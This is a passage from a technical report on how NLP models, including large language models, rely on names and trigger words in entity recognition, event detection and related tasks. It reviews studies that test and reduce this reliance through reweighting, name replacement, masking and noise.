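Al Monsur and colleagues tested whether more context helps with rare types. Language models such as Llama and Qwen read from left to right, so the vector for "became" contains nothing about "minister", which comes later. In their most successful variant, called FiLM, they average all the vectors in the sentence into one vector $s$ and use it to rescale and shift the vector $h$ of each word:

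$$h' = (W_\gamma s + b_\gamma) \odot h + (W_\beta s + b_\beta)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. Training sets the weights $W$ and $b$. This was combined with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by learning a small set of added weights instead of changing all the existing ones. The table gives results on MAVEN for models with one billion (1B) and three billion (3B) parameters.

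| | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 67.6 | 56.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 68.9 | 61.4 |
| Llama 1B, all weights trained | 64.4 | 57.2 |
| Llama 1B with LoRA | 67.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 1B with LoRA and FiLM | 68.1 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3B with LoRA | 68.6 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3B with LoRA and FiLM | 68.1 | 62.1 |

Sentence information added about two points of macro F1 to the smaller Llama but only half a point to the larger one. RoBERTa-base, a much smaller model from 2019 that uses context on both sides of each word, did almost as well as the best Llama and had the highest micro F1 in the study. FiLM may therefore mainly supply the later context that Llama lacks because it processes text in one direction. For Llama 3B, FiLM also raised macro recall from 61.1 to 66.0 but lowered macro precision from 65.7 to 60.8.

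The evidence that LoRA particularly helps rare types is weaker. Al Monsur and colleagues report that it raised Llama 1B's macro F1 by 2.66 points on the 20 most common types and by 3.02 on the 140 most common, and conclude that it helps less frequent events more. However, they also report a gain of 3.16 for the 110 most common. If each figure is an average over all the types in its group, the types ranked 111 to 140 gained only about 2.5 points (this report's calculation). The breakdown omits the 28 rarest types.

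Rebalancing the data by repeating examples of rare types did not help either. It lowered BERT's macro F1 from 53.0 to 48.2. Elsewhere the study reports 55.0 for BERT with the same LoRA setting and no repetition, so scores for apparently similar runs can differ by two points, which is as large as the gain from FiLM on Llama 1B.

None of these experiments measured whether the models relied less on triggers. An auditor could test this by scoring triggers that have their usual event type separately from those that don't, as with names. If FiLM makes better use of context, most of its gain should come from triggers with an unusual type.

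Reliance on trigger words also affects systems that decide whether two texts describe the same event, where similar triggers can make different events look identical. *Argument-Centric Causal Intervention Method for Mitigating Bias in Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution* (2025) addresses this problem.

*From Single- to Cross-Document* (2026) introduces a test in which a language model must pick the valid triggers in a sentence from three to six candidates. The wrong candidates reproduce typical mistakes from an automatic annotation system, so a model cannot succeed by accepting every word that looks like an event. But the model does not have to name the event type, so the test cannot show whether it gives a word such as "left" the same label in every sentence.

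## Running the tests on large language models

A large language model classifies by writing text. To label names, it can copy out a sentence and tag each name, for example marking "Gardens" as an organisation. Developers can prompt the model with descriptions of the labels and perhaps a few worked examples, or they can fine-tune it on labelled data as they would BERT.

Most of the tests described so far still work on large language models, because they need only the model's answers. The source of a misleading link is harder to find. A model can link a name to a label because of its pretraining, its fine-tuning data or the examples in its prompt. An auditor can count labels in the fine-tuning data as before and read the examples in the prompt, since there are usually only a few. Pretraining text is often secret, and even when it is public, it has no entity labels to count. BERT has the same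 problem on a smaller scale, but a large language model can label names without fine-tuning, so pretraining may be the only source of the link.

### Replacing the label words with letters

In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) fine-tuned eight open models from the LLaMA, Qwen, Granite and Gemma families, each with about three to nine billion parameters. The best of them on CoNLL-2003, LLaMA3.1-8B, reached an F1 of 93.9. BERT-MRC, a BERT system that treats entity recognition as answering questions about a text, reached 93.0.

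The researchers then tested whether the models recognise entities or recall name-label pairs from pretraining. In the first test, the eight models saw five labelled examples without any fine-tuning, and all scored far below their fine-tuned versions. In the second, the researchers replaced the labels with letters (A for organisation, B for person, C for location and D for miscellaneous) and fine-tuned the models on the relabelled data. They ran this test with and without an explanation of the letters, on both CoNLL-2003 and CleanCoNLL, a corrected version that is unlikely to have appeared in pretraining data.

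| Average change in F1 | CoNLL-2003 | CleanCoNLL |
|---|---|---|
| Letters explained | −0.17 | −0.04 |
| Letters not explained | +0.01 | +0.02 |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that the models do not rely on memorised pairs of names and labels. But the letters leave one kind of memorised pair intact. If $\phi(a)$ is the letter that replaces label $a$, then for every name $e$ in the fine-tuning data

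$$P(\phi(a) \mid e) = P(a \mid e)$$

If the OntoNotes labels were replaced with the same letters, "Gardens" would be labeled C 13 times and A twice, so a model could learn the link between the name and the class just as easily. A lookup table that gives each word its most frequent training label would score the same whether the labels were letters or words, even though it only recalls pairs.

The test is also weak evidence about pretraining. A model that already treats "Paris" as a place only has to learn that the label for places is now C, and CoNLL-2003 has over 7,000 locations to learn this from. The result mainly rules out the narrower possibility that the model needs the familiar label word to give the right answer.

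The low scores with five examples are also inconclusive, because a model may associate every name with a type and still break CoNLL-2003's labeling rules. These rules are detailed (for example, nationalities count as miscellaneous), and five examples can't convey them all.

Average F1 is also a coarse measure here. A change of 0.17 points amounts to about ten of the roughly 5,600 names in the test set, and gains by some models can cancel losses by others. Scores on minority mentions, where the correct label differs from the name's usual one, would be more informative.

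### Wrong types and the "Permian" example

The same study sorted the errors of LLaMA3.1-8B and BERT-MRC on CoNLL-2003. Wrong entity types made up 38.2% of LLaMA's errors and 29.0% of BERT-MRC's. Zhan and colleagues suggest that LLaMA's knowledge from pretraining conflicts with the dataset's labelling rules.

These percentages are shares of each model's errors, and the two models make different numbers of errors. BERT-MRC misses many more names, which lowers the share of every other kind of error. This report's estimate, based on the shares and the F1 scores, is about 160 wrong types for each model. It assumes that a wrong type counts as one error in the shares but as both a false positive and a false negative in F1. LLaMA's larger share is therefore poor evidence that it chooses the wrong type more often.

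Zhan and colleagues give the example of a sentence about "Permian cash prices". The reference label for "Permian" is miscellaneous, because the CoNLL-2003 rules put adjectives derived from names in that class. BERT-MRC predicts this label, but LLaMA predicts "location". Pretraining is a plausible cause, since the Permian Basin is an oil-producing region, but one example is not enough to confirm it. The context also allows a place name, as in "Texas cash prices", so the error seems to be more about a labelling convention than about a name overriding clear context.

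Some of the counted errors may also come from mistakes in the reference labels. In another example, LLaMA labels "Super 12" as miscellaneous in a sentence about playing for New South Wales, while the reference gives it no label. The study's instructions list events under miscellaneous, so LLaMA's answer is reasonable if "Super 12" names a competition.

### Names that contradict the context

Earlier studies provide clearer cases of a model relying on a name instead of the sentence. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" and asked whether Gates was a founder or a visitor in that context. It answered "founder". They then replaced the two names with placeholders, telling the model that the person could be Gates, Jeff Bezos or Steve Jobs and the company could be Google, Microsoft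 or Meta. This time the model answered "visitor".

For a larger test, they used pairs of names placed in sentences that express a different relation from the original one. Their memorisation ratio compares the chances of the two answers:

$$\text{memorisation ratio} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{p_{\text{old}} + p_{\text{new}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}$ is the chance that the model answers with the original relation, and $p_{\text{new}}$ is the chance that it answers with the correct new one. With placeholders defined by lists of similar names, GPT-3.5 reached an F1 of 71.8. Without the definitions, the memorisation ratio fell to zero, but F1 also fell to 37.9. Removing the names therefore removed both the misleading link and information the model needed.

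The order of the lists also affected the memorisation ratio, which rose significantly when the original person and company were in the same position in their lists. The model could apparently match the two names again and recover the old relation.

Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, looked for a connection with pretraining frequency. They tested six language models on 49 names that can mean a company or something else, such as Apple, Amazon and Boeing. To find a model's preferred reading, they asked it what a list of such names had in common. They then asked for a property that fits only one reading, such as a founding year or a date of birth.

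| Correct reading chosen | Preferred reading | Other reading |
|---|---|---|
| Property only, as in "founding year of Apple" | 85.4% | 74.5% |
| Property and type, as in "founding year of company Apple" | 99.0% | 85.1% |

Stating the type helped with both readings but did not close the gap between them. Even when asked for the birth date of "a person Boeing", one model replied that Boeing is a company. The gap varied by model. With only the property given, GPT-4o scored 93.9% on preferred readings and 83.7% on the others, while Llama 3 scored 87.8% and 85.7%.

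Pretraining counts were unavailable, so Sedova and colleagues used Wikipedia page views instead. The preferred reading was usually the one whose page had more views. This is consistent with an effect of pretraining frequency, but page views measure what people read about, which can differ from how often a model saw each meaning in training. The sample is also small, so a difference of 11 points is only about five names per model.

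### Replacing names in newer models

Sentiment classification allows a cleaner test than entity recognition, because changing a person's name need not change the correct label. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences and asked seven models for the sentiment towards the politician. They repeated this in six languages. They chose sentences that would still make sense with another politician's name, and adjusted the grammar to match the politician's gender.

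Their inconsistency score averages the entropy of the answers over $m$ sentences:

$$IC = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} H(Y_i), \qquad H(Y_i) = -\sum_y p_i(y)\log p_i(y)$$

Here $p_i(y)$ is the share of names for which sentence $i$ receives label $y$. The entropy is zero if every name gets the same label, and 0.47 bits if 90% of the names get "positive" and 10% get "neutral".

Every combination of model and language gave inconsistent answers. The larger versions of Qwen and Llama were more accurate than the smaller ones but showed stronger political preferences, with more negative answers for far-right politicians. Replacing the politicians with plausible invented people reduced the inconsistency, so part of it must come from what the models had learned about the real politicians. The experiment cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training before release.

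To test reasoning, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles and replaced the names, numbers and dates with fictitious ones, keeping totals and timelines consistent. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered the same 1,200 questions about the original and altered texts. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, all nine did significantly worse on the altered texts. The largest reported drop for one kind of question was 15.7 points.

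If the models had been recalling stored facts, they should often have given the answer from the original article, but they rarely did. Familiar details therefore seem to make a text easier to reason about in some more general way. The main comparison changes numbers as well as names, so names alone may not explain the drops. It also does not test the effect of a misleading name, because the original texts are true and the altered ones contain no familiar names.

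In entity recognition, language models differed widely on the unusual personal names collected by Pham and colleagues. GPT-5 found only 12% of the names that resemble minerals, while the smaller GPT-5-mini found 58%. Both found at least 97% of common first names. Recognition also depended on the surrounding text. For at least 10% of the names in each unusual group, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised the name in some of the researchers' five short texts but not in others.

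### Examples in the prompt

An example in the prompt can change how a model treats names without any retraining. Pham and colleagues added an instruction to consider unusual names carefully and one example in which "Italys" was a person. Recall for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 78% to 95% on all the unusual names, and from 33% to 83% on those resembling minerals. With the instruction alone, recall on the mineral-like names stayed at 33%, so the example probably accounted for most of the improvement.

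This improvement may come with new errors that the test cannot detect. The test scores only people's names, so a model's score would not drop if it began to label real minerals as people. An auditor should include things with similar names, such as the mineral adamite alongside the surname Adomite.

Studies that reverse the labels in a prompt's examples differ on how far the prompt can override pretraining. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gave small language models film reviews with "positive" and "negative" swapped. About half of the answers followed the swapped labels (51.6% on one dataset and 52.6% on another), which is what random guessing would produce. The paper also reports that no answer matched both the true label and the swapped one, but this was inevitable because the two always differ.

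By contrast, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested, including some with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters, could learn swapped labels on tasks such as hate speech detection. Small size alone therefore does not prevent a model from learning swapped labels. The two studies used different tasks and measures, which may explain the disagreement.

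Swapping labels is a harder test than replacing them with letters, because "positive" already has a meaning that conflicts with its new use. Neither study changes the label of one name while leaving the others alone. An auditor could do this with "Gardens" by labelling it a location in the prompt, then an organisation, and checking whether the model's label for it changes in a sentence that is clearly about a company.

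### Correlations planted in the training data

Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown training data by creating a correlation themselves. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, generated 20,000 fictional people with six attributes, such as birth city and employer, and linked some surnames to particular values. With probability $\rho$, a person has the value linked to their surname, and otherwise the value is random. If there are $K$ possible values, the share of people with a surname who have its linked value is

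$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}$$

When $K$ is large, a $\rho$ of 0.87 therefore gives a surname about the same skew as "Gardens". This link can exist even when no value is rare.

They trained models with 100 million to one billion parameters on texts about half of the people, then fine-tuned them to answer questions and to say "I don't know" about people they had not seen. As $\rho$ rose, the models recalled fewer facts about people they had seen and refused less often to answer about people they had not. Larger models did no better. The loss of recall is striking because a higher $\rho$ makes the surname a better guide to the answer, so guessing should have become more accurate.

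Confidence was also a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Methods that detect wrong answers from a model's uncertainty or internal values became much less accurate as $\rho$ rose. The same happened when the researchers took SmolLM2-1.7B, which had already had ordinary pretraining, and trained it further on the correlated data. An auditor who checks only low-confidence answers would therefore miss many errors caused by names.

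To look for the same pattern in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two other models, Wang, Dong and colleagues used Wikipedia to estimate how strongly the entities in each question were linked to those in the model's answer. They divided the number of articles mentioning both by the number mentioning either. When this overlap was higher, answers were more confident and more consistent, and errors were harder to detect in the two models whose internal values the researchers could inspect. This part of the study is observational. Overlap may also reflect how plausible an answer is, and Wikipedia is only a small part of these models' training data.

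Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, planted a different correlation, between the topic of a fact and the grammatical pattern of the sentence. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on pairs such as Paris and France, using one pattern for each kind of fact. They then tested the models with either the usual pattern or one from another kind of fact. The sentences expressed only a general association, so switching patterns should not have changed the answer.

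| Accuracy | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B | OLMo-2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pattern, training wording | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Usual pattern, key words replaced by antonyms | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Pattern from another kind of fact | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The models kept giving the expected answer when the meaning of the sentence changed, but often failed when only its pattern changed. The shortcut here came from the context, so a model that relies less on names may still misread a sentence, as with the sports results in CoNLL-2003. The correlation was also perfect in training, so the models saw no exceptions from which they could have learned to ignore the pattern.

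Shaib and colleagues report similar drops in GPT-4o but call those results speculative, because they do not know whether its training included the relevant data. Their method also counts a pattern as familiar if the model answers correctly with it and as unfamiliar if it does not, so this selection itself causes some of the later drop on reworded versions. The experiment with planted patterns avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the patterns in advance.

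### Which models the tests cover

No study here combines a current language model, known label counts for each name and sentences whose context settles the label.

| Models | Test | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned for entity recognition | Labels replaced with letters | Names whose correct label goes against their usual one |
| GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.0 and others, prompted | Personal names that resemble other things | Contexts that rule out the misleading type |
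| Seven models, including Llama 3-70B and GPT-4o-mini, prompted | Politicians' names in sentiment classification | Newer models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5 and others, prompted | Invented names and numbers in question answering | Familiar names that contradict the text |
| Models of 0.1 to 13 billion parameters, trained on planted correlations | Surnames or sentence patterns | Entity recognition |

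Several of the prompted models write out their reasoning before answering. Zhan and colleagues did not fine-tune such models for entity recognition or try reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of training on reference ones. None of these studies used NRB, the set of Wikipedia sentences with misleading names. The event detection study by Al Monsur and colleagues did not score triggers separately by their usual event type. Developers have released stronger models than any in the table.

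An auditor with access to an open model could fill much of this gap by testing it before and after fine-tuning. In an invented example, the prompted model labels "Gardens" a location in 20 of 100 sentences that are clearly about a company, and labels "Orchards" a location in 18. After fine-tuning on data that contains "Gardens" but not "Orchards", the counts rise to 35 for "Gardens" and fall to 16 for "Orchards". The similar initial rates suggest that the original errors come from pretraining or the prompt. Fine-tuning then adds 15 errors for "Gardens" and removes two for "Orchards", which suggests that about 17 of the 35 errors come from the examples of "Gardens" in the fine-tuning data.

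## Changing the training with class weights, replaced names and noise

Trying to fix an error can also test its cause. If a label's rarity produces the error, giving rare labels more weight in training should remove it. If the name's own distribution produces the error, reweighting should fail or even make it worse, and changing how the name appears in training should work better. Calculations without a cited source are original to this report.

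### Giving rare labels more weight

Ordinary training minimises the average of $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label $y$. Inverse-frequency weighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight that is smaller for more common labels. With $N$ examples, $K$ labels and $n_k$ examples of label $k$, a usual choice is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{y_i}\log p_{y_i}, \qquad w_k = \frac{N}{K\,n_k}$$

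Every label then has the same total weight. Picking a label uniformly at random and then one of its examples does the same on average. Each example is then drawn with probability $1/(K n_k)$, as given in *Decoupled Training for Long-Tailed Classification With Stochastic Representations* (2023). A milder version, square-root sampling, draws labels in proportion to $\sqrt{n_k}$.

Focal loss weights examples by difficulty. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, developed it for finding objects in images, where empty background vastly outnumbers objects:

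$$FL = -\alpha_y(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\log p_y$$

With $\gamma = 2$, the value that worked best for them, an example's loss falls to a hundredth of its usual value when the correct label already has a probability of 0.9, and stays at a quarter or more when that probability is 0.5 or less. The factor $\alpha_y$ is an optional class weight.

The third method retrains only the output layer. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, first train an image classifier on the data as it is. They then freeze everything below the output layer, reset that layer's weights and train it again with equal sampling of the labels. They also tried a shortcut without retraining, called τ-normalisation. Common classes tend to end up with longer weight vectors, so it divides each vector by a power of its length:

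$$\tilde{w}_k = \frac{w_k}{\lVert w_k\rVert^{\tau}}$$

Kang and colleagues conclude that imbalance may do little harm to the lower layers. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) reports that balanced retraining improves accuracy on rare classes even when the first stage already uses a loss that adjusts for label frequency.

### What class weights do to "Chinese" and "Gardens"

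Class weights change the odds between two labels for a name $e$ by the ratio of the weights:

$$\frac{n_{e,a}\,w_a}{n_{e,b}\,w_b} = \frac{n_{e,a}}{n_{e,b}} \times \frac{n_b}{n_a}$$

Class weights cancel the label skew in the two-term identity and leave the factor specific to the name. Using the OntoNotes totals estimated earlier, with 81,828 names across 18 labels, a location gets a weight of about 3.0 and an organisation about 0.35. The 13 examples of "Gardens" as a location then count as 39, and the two as an organisation count as 0.7.

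The table gives the odds that a model would fit to a sentence whose context offers no clue.

| Training method | "Gardens", location to organisation | "Chinese", nationality to language |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 6.5 | 28 |
| Square-root sampling | 19 | 5.5 to 10 |
| Full class weights | 55 | 1.1 to 3.8 |
| Focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ and no class weights | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Equal weight for each label of the name | 1 | 1 |

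Full class weights shrink the correlation for "Chinese" and enlarge the one for "Gardens". But if they bring the odds for "Chinese" close to even, the model will mislabel the word in many unclear sentences where it refers to nationality, by far its more common use.

Focal loss appears to help both names, but it flattens every prediction in the same way, including those based on context. A model that fitted the data perfectly would choose the same label in each sentence with or without focal loss. Any real benefit has to come during training, when the two "Gardens" examples that the model gets wrong would account for more of the gradient.

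### Balancing each combination of name and label

The last row of the table comes from weighting each combination of name and label by $1/n_{e,k}$ instead of weighting the label as a whole. Researchers call these combinations groups and usually judge a model by its accuracy on the group where it does worst. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that simple balancing of classes and groups matched more complicated methods.

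In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) separate the effect of groups from that of labels. They retrained the output layers of image classifiers and BERT on held-out data, varying the size of the small groups from 5% to 100% of the large ones. Retraining clearly helped only when the groups were better balanced in the held-out data than in the original training data.

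The MNLI results are the most relevant to names. MNLI's three labels are equally common, but negation words in the second sentence tend to go with "contradiction". Balancing the labels cannot change this correlation, and no version of retraining the output layer on data with the same group proportions did better than ordinary training.

Balancing labels can also make a small group smaller. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, studied bird photographs in which land birds outnumber water birds by 3.3 to 1, and few of the land birds appear over water. Deleting land birds until the classes were equal removed most of the ones over water, and accuracy on the worst group fell. "Gardens" as an organisation is also a rare use within the more common label. Deleting organisations at random until they matched the number of locations would remove both examples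 of it 78% of the time.

Giving the rare class more weight while keeping all the data made accuracy on the worst group rise at first and then collapse as training continued. This happened on two datasets with strong class imbalance, one of them online comments classified by BERT. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the models overfitted the few examples in the smallest group. On the comments, deleting examples of the common class until the ratio was 3 to 1 and then correcting the remaining imbalance by sampling worked better, reaching 77.6% accuracy on the worst group.

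These benchmarks have four or six groups, most with plenty of examples. Names create thousands of groups, many of them empty, and no weight can balance an empty group. For "Gardens", two sentences would carry half of the name's weight, and a large model could memorise them.

Findings by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that group labels are more useful for choosing a model than for training it. An auditor who has collected a few hundred minority mentions could therefore use some to choose between training methods or decide when to stop training, and keep the rest for the final test.

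### Rebalancing in entity recognition and event detection

Nan and colleagues tested these rebalancing methods as baselines for their counterfactual method. The table gives macro F1 on labels with few training examples. BiLSTM and C-GCN are networks from before BERT. The BiLSTM reads each sentence in both directions, and C-GCN also uses the sentence's grammatical structure.

| | OntoNotes 5.0 | ATIS | ACE2005 | MAVEN |
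|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 69.9 | 69.0 | 35.6 | 40.7 |
| C-GCN | 69.8 | 65.3 | 44.1 | 51.7 |
| Focal loss | 65.5 | 49.8 | 42.9 | 51.5 |
| Retrained output layer | 68.5 | 71.7 | 47.4 | 55.4 |
| τ-normalisation | 66.7 | 68.0 | 35.6 | 26.7 |

On the two event datasets, focal loss and retraining beat the plain BiLSTM by 7 to 15 points, so label rarity probably causes part of the poor performance on them. On OntoNotes, the source of "Gardens", every rebalancing method did worse than the BiLSTM. Changing the network without rebalancing helped about as much as focal loss on the event data, which makes the gains less impressive. Rebalancing can also fail with newer encoders. In the study by Al Monsur and colleagues, repeating examples of rare event types lowered BERT's macro F1.

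A method can raise its recall on a rare label simply by predicting that label more often. On the rarest relations in NYT24, a relation extraction dataset, retraining the output layer gave a mean recall of 66.0 but a macro F1 of 24.2, while C-GCN had a mean recall of 24.0 and a macro F1 of 26.7. The retrained model must have produced many false positives.

None of these scores measures reliance on names, because they average over labels. A direct test would split the minority mentions into two groups, those where the name's usual label is more common in the dataset than the correct label and those where it is less common. Class weights should reduce errors in the first group, which includes names like "Chinese", and increase them in the second, which includes names like "Gardens". If they reduced errors equally in both groups, they would have to be doing something other than correcting label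 skew.

### Replacing names in the training data

Replacing names can be used to correct spurious entity-label correlations as well as to test for them. A program copies each training sentence, replaces the names in the copy with others of the same type, and adds the copy to the training data. *Enhancing NER Performance in Low-Resource Pakistani Languages using Cross-Lingual Data Augmentation* (2025) describes this procedure and a second one in which the language model LLaMA3 chooses the new names.

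How the program draws the replacements determines whether this weakens the link between a name and a label. If it draws names in proportion to how often they occur with the label, the copies will contain "Gardens" about 13 times as a location and twice as an organisation, and the odds stay at 6.5. If it draws from a list of distinct names, each is equally likely to be chosen. Suppose that location names and organisation names both occur four times on average. The copies will then contain "Gardens" about four times under each label, and the odds in the combined data will fall to about 2.8.

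Neither method gives a name a label that it never had in training. If "Obama" occurs only as a person, it is not on the list of locations, so it never replaces one. The copies can still help indirectly because they pair each context with several names, which makes the context a more reliable clue than any one name.

Filtering the copies can remove the most useful ones. According to Ghaddar and colleagues, an earlier method called CFGen keeps a new sentence only if a model trained on the original data labels the replacement correctly. If that model labels "Gardens" a location in a sentence about a company, the filter discards an example that could correct the mistake. *SSDAU* (2026) reports that constrained replacement with consistency filtering works better than unconstrained changes for extracting entities and relations together. An auditor should still check what such a filter removes,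 since the average score can rise even if these examples are lost.

*Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared CFGen with replacements written by GPT-3.5. The table gives BERT's micro F1 on ordinary test data after training on small samples, with or without the extra sentences.

| Dataset and examples per label | No extra data | CFGen | GPT-3.5 |
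|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003, 5 | 40.6 | 47.8 | 49.1 |
| CoNLL-2003, 20 | 66.5 | 69.9 | 73.0 |
| CoNLL-2003, 50 | 75.9 | 76.2 | 77.4 |
| OntoNotes, 5 | 46.0 | 50.5 | 52.4 |
| OntoNotes, 20 | 62.4 | 65.1 | 63.2 |
| OntoNotes, 50 | 68.0 | 67.4 | 67.7 |

The gains are large with five examples per label but mostly disappear with 50. Much of the gain with five examples may come from showing the model more names and sentences, which would help even if the model relied on names as much as before.

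Generated examples can also introduce new faults. On TACRED, the relation dataset, GPT-3.5's sentences lowered BERT's F1 from 27.7 to 20.9 with 50 examples per label. Li and colleagues read 100 generated relation examples and found that the main errors were reversing the order of the two entities and attaching the new relation to the wrong entities. GPT-3.5 also produced certain relations more often than others as new labels, so examples meant to break one correlation made the labels less balanced.

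Language models may do worse in languages they have seen little text in. *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* (2026) reports that generated sentences lowered entity recognition performance in Fongbe, a West African language, by 1.81%. About 30% of the examples the researchers inspected had inconsistent name boundaries, and about 25% had names that broke Fongbe naming conventions. Generated sentences slightly improved part-of-speech tagging, which doesn't require marking name boundaries.

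### Keeping the cue and rewriting the context

A language model can also supply the missing combinations of name and label by keeping the name and rewriting the rest of the sentence. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, did this for natural language inference. In the training data, a second sentence containing "nobody is" always contradicts the first. GPT-5-mini kept the second sentence and edited the first until the correct label changed, and two language models had to approve the result. Each cue then occurred equally often with the original label and a different one.

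Román Jaimes fine-tuned ELECTRA-Small, a compact encoder, and counted how often it labelled both the original pair and the edited one correctly.

| Training | Both versions correct | Accuracy on ordinary data |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 63.5% | 89.4% |
| Then original and edited pairs with the cues | 81.0% | 84.1% |
| The same, plus a fresh sample of ordinary data in each epoch | 81.0% | 88.4% |

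Mixing in ordinary data avoided most of the loss in accuracy. The gain may be smaller on other material, because the training and test pairs came from the same process and targeted many of the same cues. The edits also reduced the share of "neutral" labels from a third of the data to a sixth among the pairs with the cues, since no edited pair had that label.

For "Gardens", the equivalent would be to write varied sentences in which the name belongs to a company, which could provide contexts that two examples cannot. But if the new sentences made organisation as common as location for this name, the model would lose a useful default to location for sentences that don't make the label clear.

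### Adding noise to the names

Ghaddar and colleagues took a more direct approach, with three changes to training that make names less useful to the model:

- **Masking:** they add copies of training sentences in which BERT's mask token replaces a name.
- **Freezing:** they keep the lower half of BERT fixed during fine-tuning, to preserve the use of context that it learned in pretraining.
- **Noise:** they add a learned vector to the input vectors of a name's words, which makes the name look like another type.

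The noise works as follows. For a mention of type $t$, the program picks a wrong type $t'$ with a probability of 0.8. If "New York" is a location and the wrong type is person, it adds the vector for "location to person" to each of the name's words:

$$x_i' = x_i + E'_{t \rightarrow t'}$$

The model then predicts both the true label and the wrong label. Training adjusts the noise vectors $E'$ and a small extra output layer to predict the wrong label, which puts misleading evidence into the input. It adjusts the rest of the model to predict the true label despite that evidence, which the model can do by relying more on the context. There is no noise at test time.

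The table shows the results for BERT-large, including those on NRB, the test with misleading names, and on its control set, WTS.

| F1 | CoNLL-2003 test | NRB | WTS | OntoNotes test | NRB | WTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.8 | 75.6 | 98.6 | 89.9 | 75.4 | 95.1 |
| Masking | 92.9 | 82.9 | 98.4 | 89.8 | 77.3 | 96.5 |
| Freezing | 92.7 | 83.1 | 98.4 | 89.9 | 79.8 | 96.0 |
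| Noise | 92.7 | 86.1 | 98.3 | 90.1 | 85.8 | 95.2 |
| All three | 92.8 | 89.7 | 97.9 | 89.9 | 88.8 | 95.6 |

Noise alone raised NRB scores by more than ten points, and the three changes together removed over half of the remaining shortfall. Scores on the ordinary tests barely changed, so a developer who looked only at those would see no reason to use these methods. In seven other languages, the full combination raised BERT-base's NRB score by 3 to 10 points. Its ordinary score fell by 0.6 to 1.5 points in all seven, which suggests that the combination slightly reduces ordinary performance.

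None of the three changes alters how common the labels are, so the improvement is strong evidence that label rarity was not the main cause of the NRB errors. It is weaker evidence about whether the training counts of individual names caused them, because noise and masking would also weaken links from other sources, such as pretraining. Freezing leaves the names in the data unchanged but helped about as much as masking on CoNLL-2003, so some of the errors seem to arise when fine-tuning overwrites what BERT had learned about context.

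The noise may reveal the correct label, because each vector depends on the true type as well as the wrong one. A model could learn to recognise the "location to person" vector and infer the true type from it. The gains on NRB, which has no noise, suggest that this was not the main effect. A control with random noise on the same words would show how much the misleading direction matters.

### When the sentence needs the name

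Masking relies on the rest of the sentence being enough to determine the label. Ghaddar and colleagues mask a name, or add noise to it, only if three words that are not part of a name come directly before or after it. This rules out bare lists of names, but three words may not be enough to determine the label, as in "James won the league".

Training on such a sentence teaches the model how often each label occurs in that context. If the context gives no clue to the label, the best guess is the most common label in the dataset. Hiding names can therefore make a model depend more on label frequency. This is harmless when the main labels are equally common, as in CoNLL-2003, but could hurt rare labels in a long-tailed dataset.

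This seems to have done little damage to BERT. On WTS, where a model needs the names to do well, BERT-large trained on CoNLL-2003 lost less than a point. One reason is that the masked sentences were added to the original ones, so the model still saw every original name. The older ELMo-LSTM lost 1.4 points on WTS with masking and noise, while its NRB score rose from 31.7 to 45.7.

A safer rule would hide a name only where readers, or several context-only models, can rule out the other labels without it. It would hide the name in sentences like the one about Fukui Prefecture, but keep it in "James won the league" and "Washington opposed the plan". This leaves fewer sentences to train on, and probably fewest for rare labels, which already have the fewest contexts.

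## Estimating a name's effect on a prediction and subtracting it

Hiding names, adding noise to them and reweighting labels all require new training. Another approach corrects the model's scores after training. It runs the model a second time with part of the sentence hidden, uses the result to estimate how much the name contributed, and subtracts that amount. Calculations without a cited source are original to this report.

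### Predicting a relation from the names alone

The idea is simplest in relation extraction, where the dataset marks the two entities and the model only has to choose the relation between them. In *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested IRE, a version of RoBERTa whose input also marks each entity's type. They hid every word except the two entities and ran the model again. Among sentences for which IRE had originally chosen a person's job title, employer or origin as the relation, it gave the same answer in more than half of cases, and the original answer was among its top two in more than 80%.

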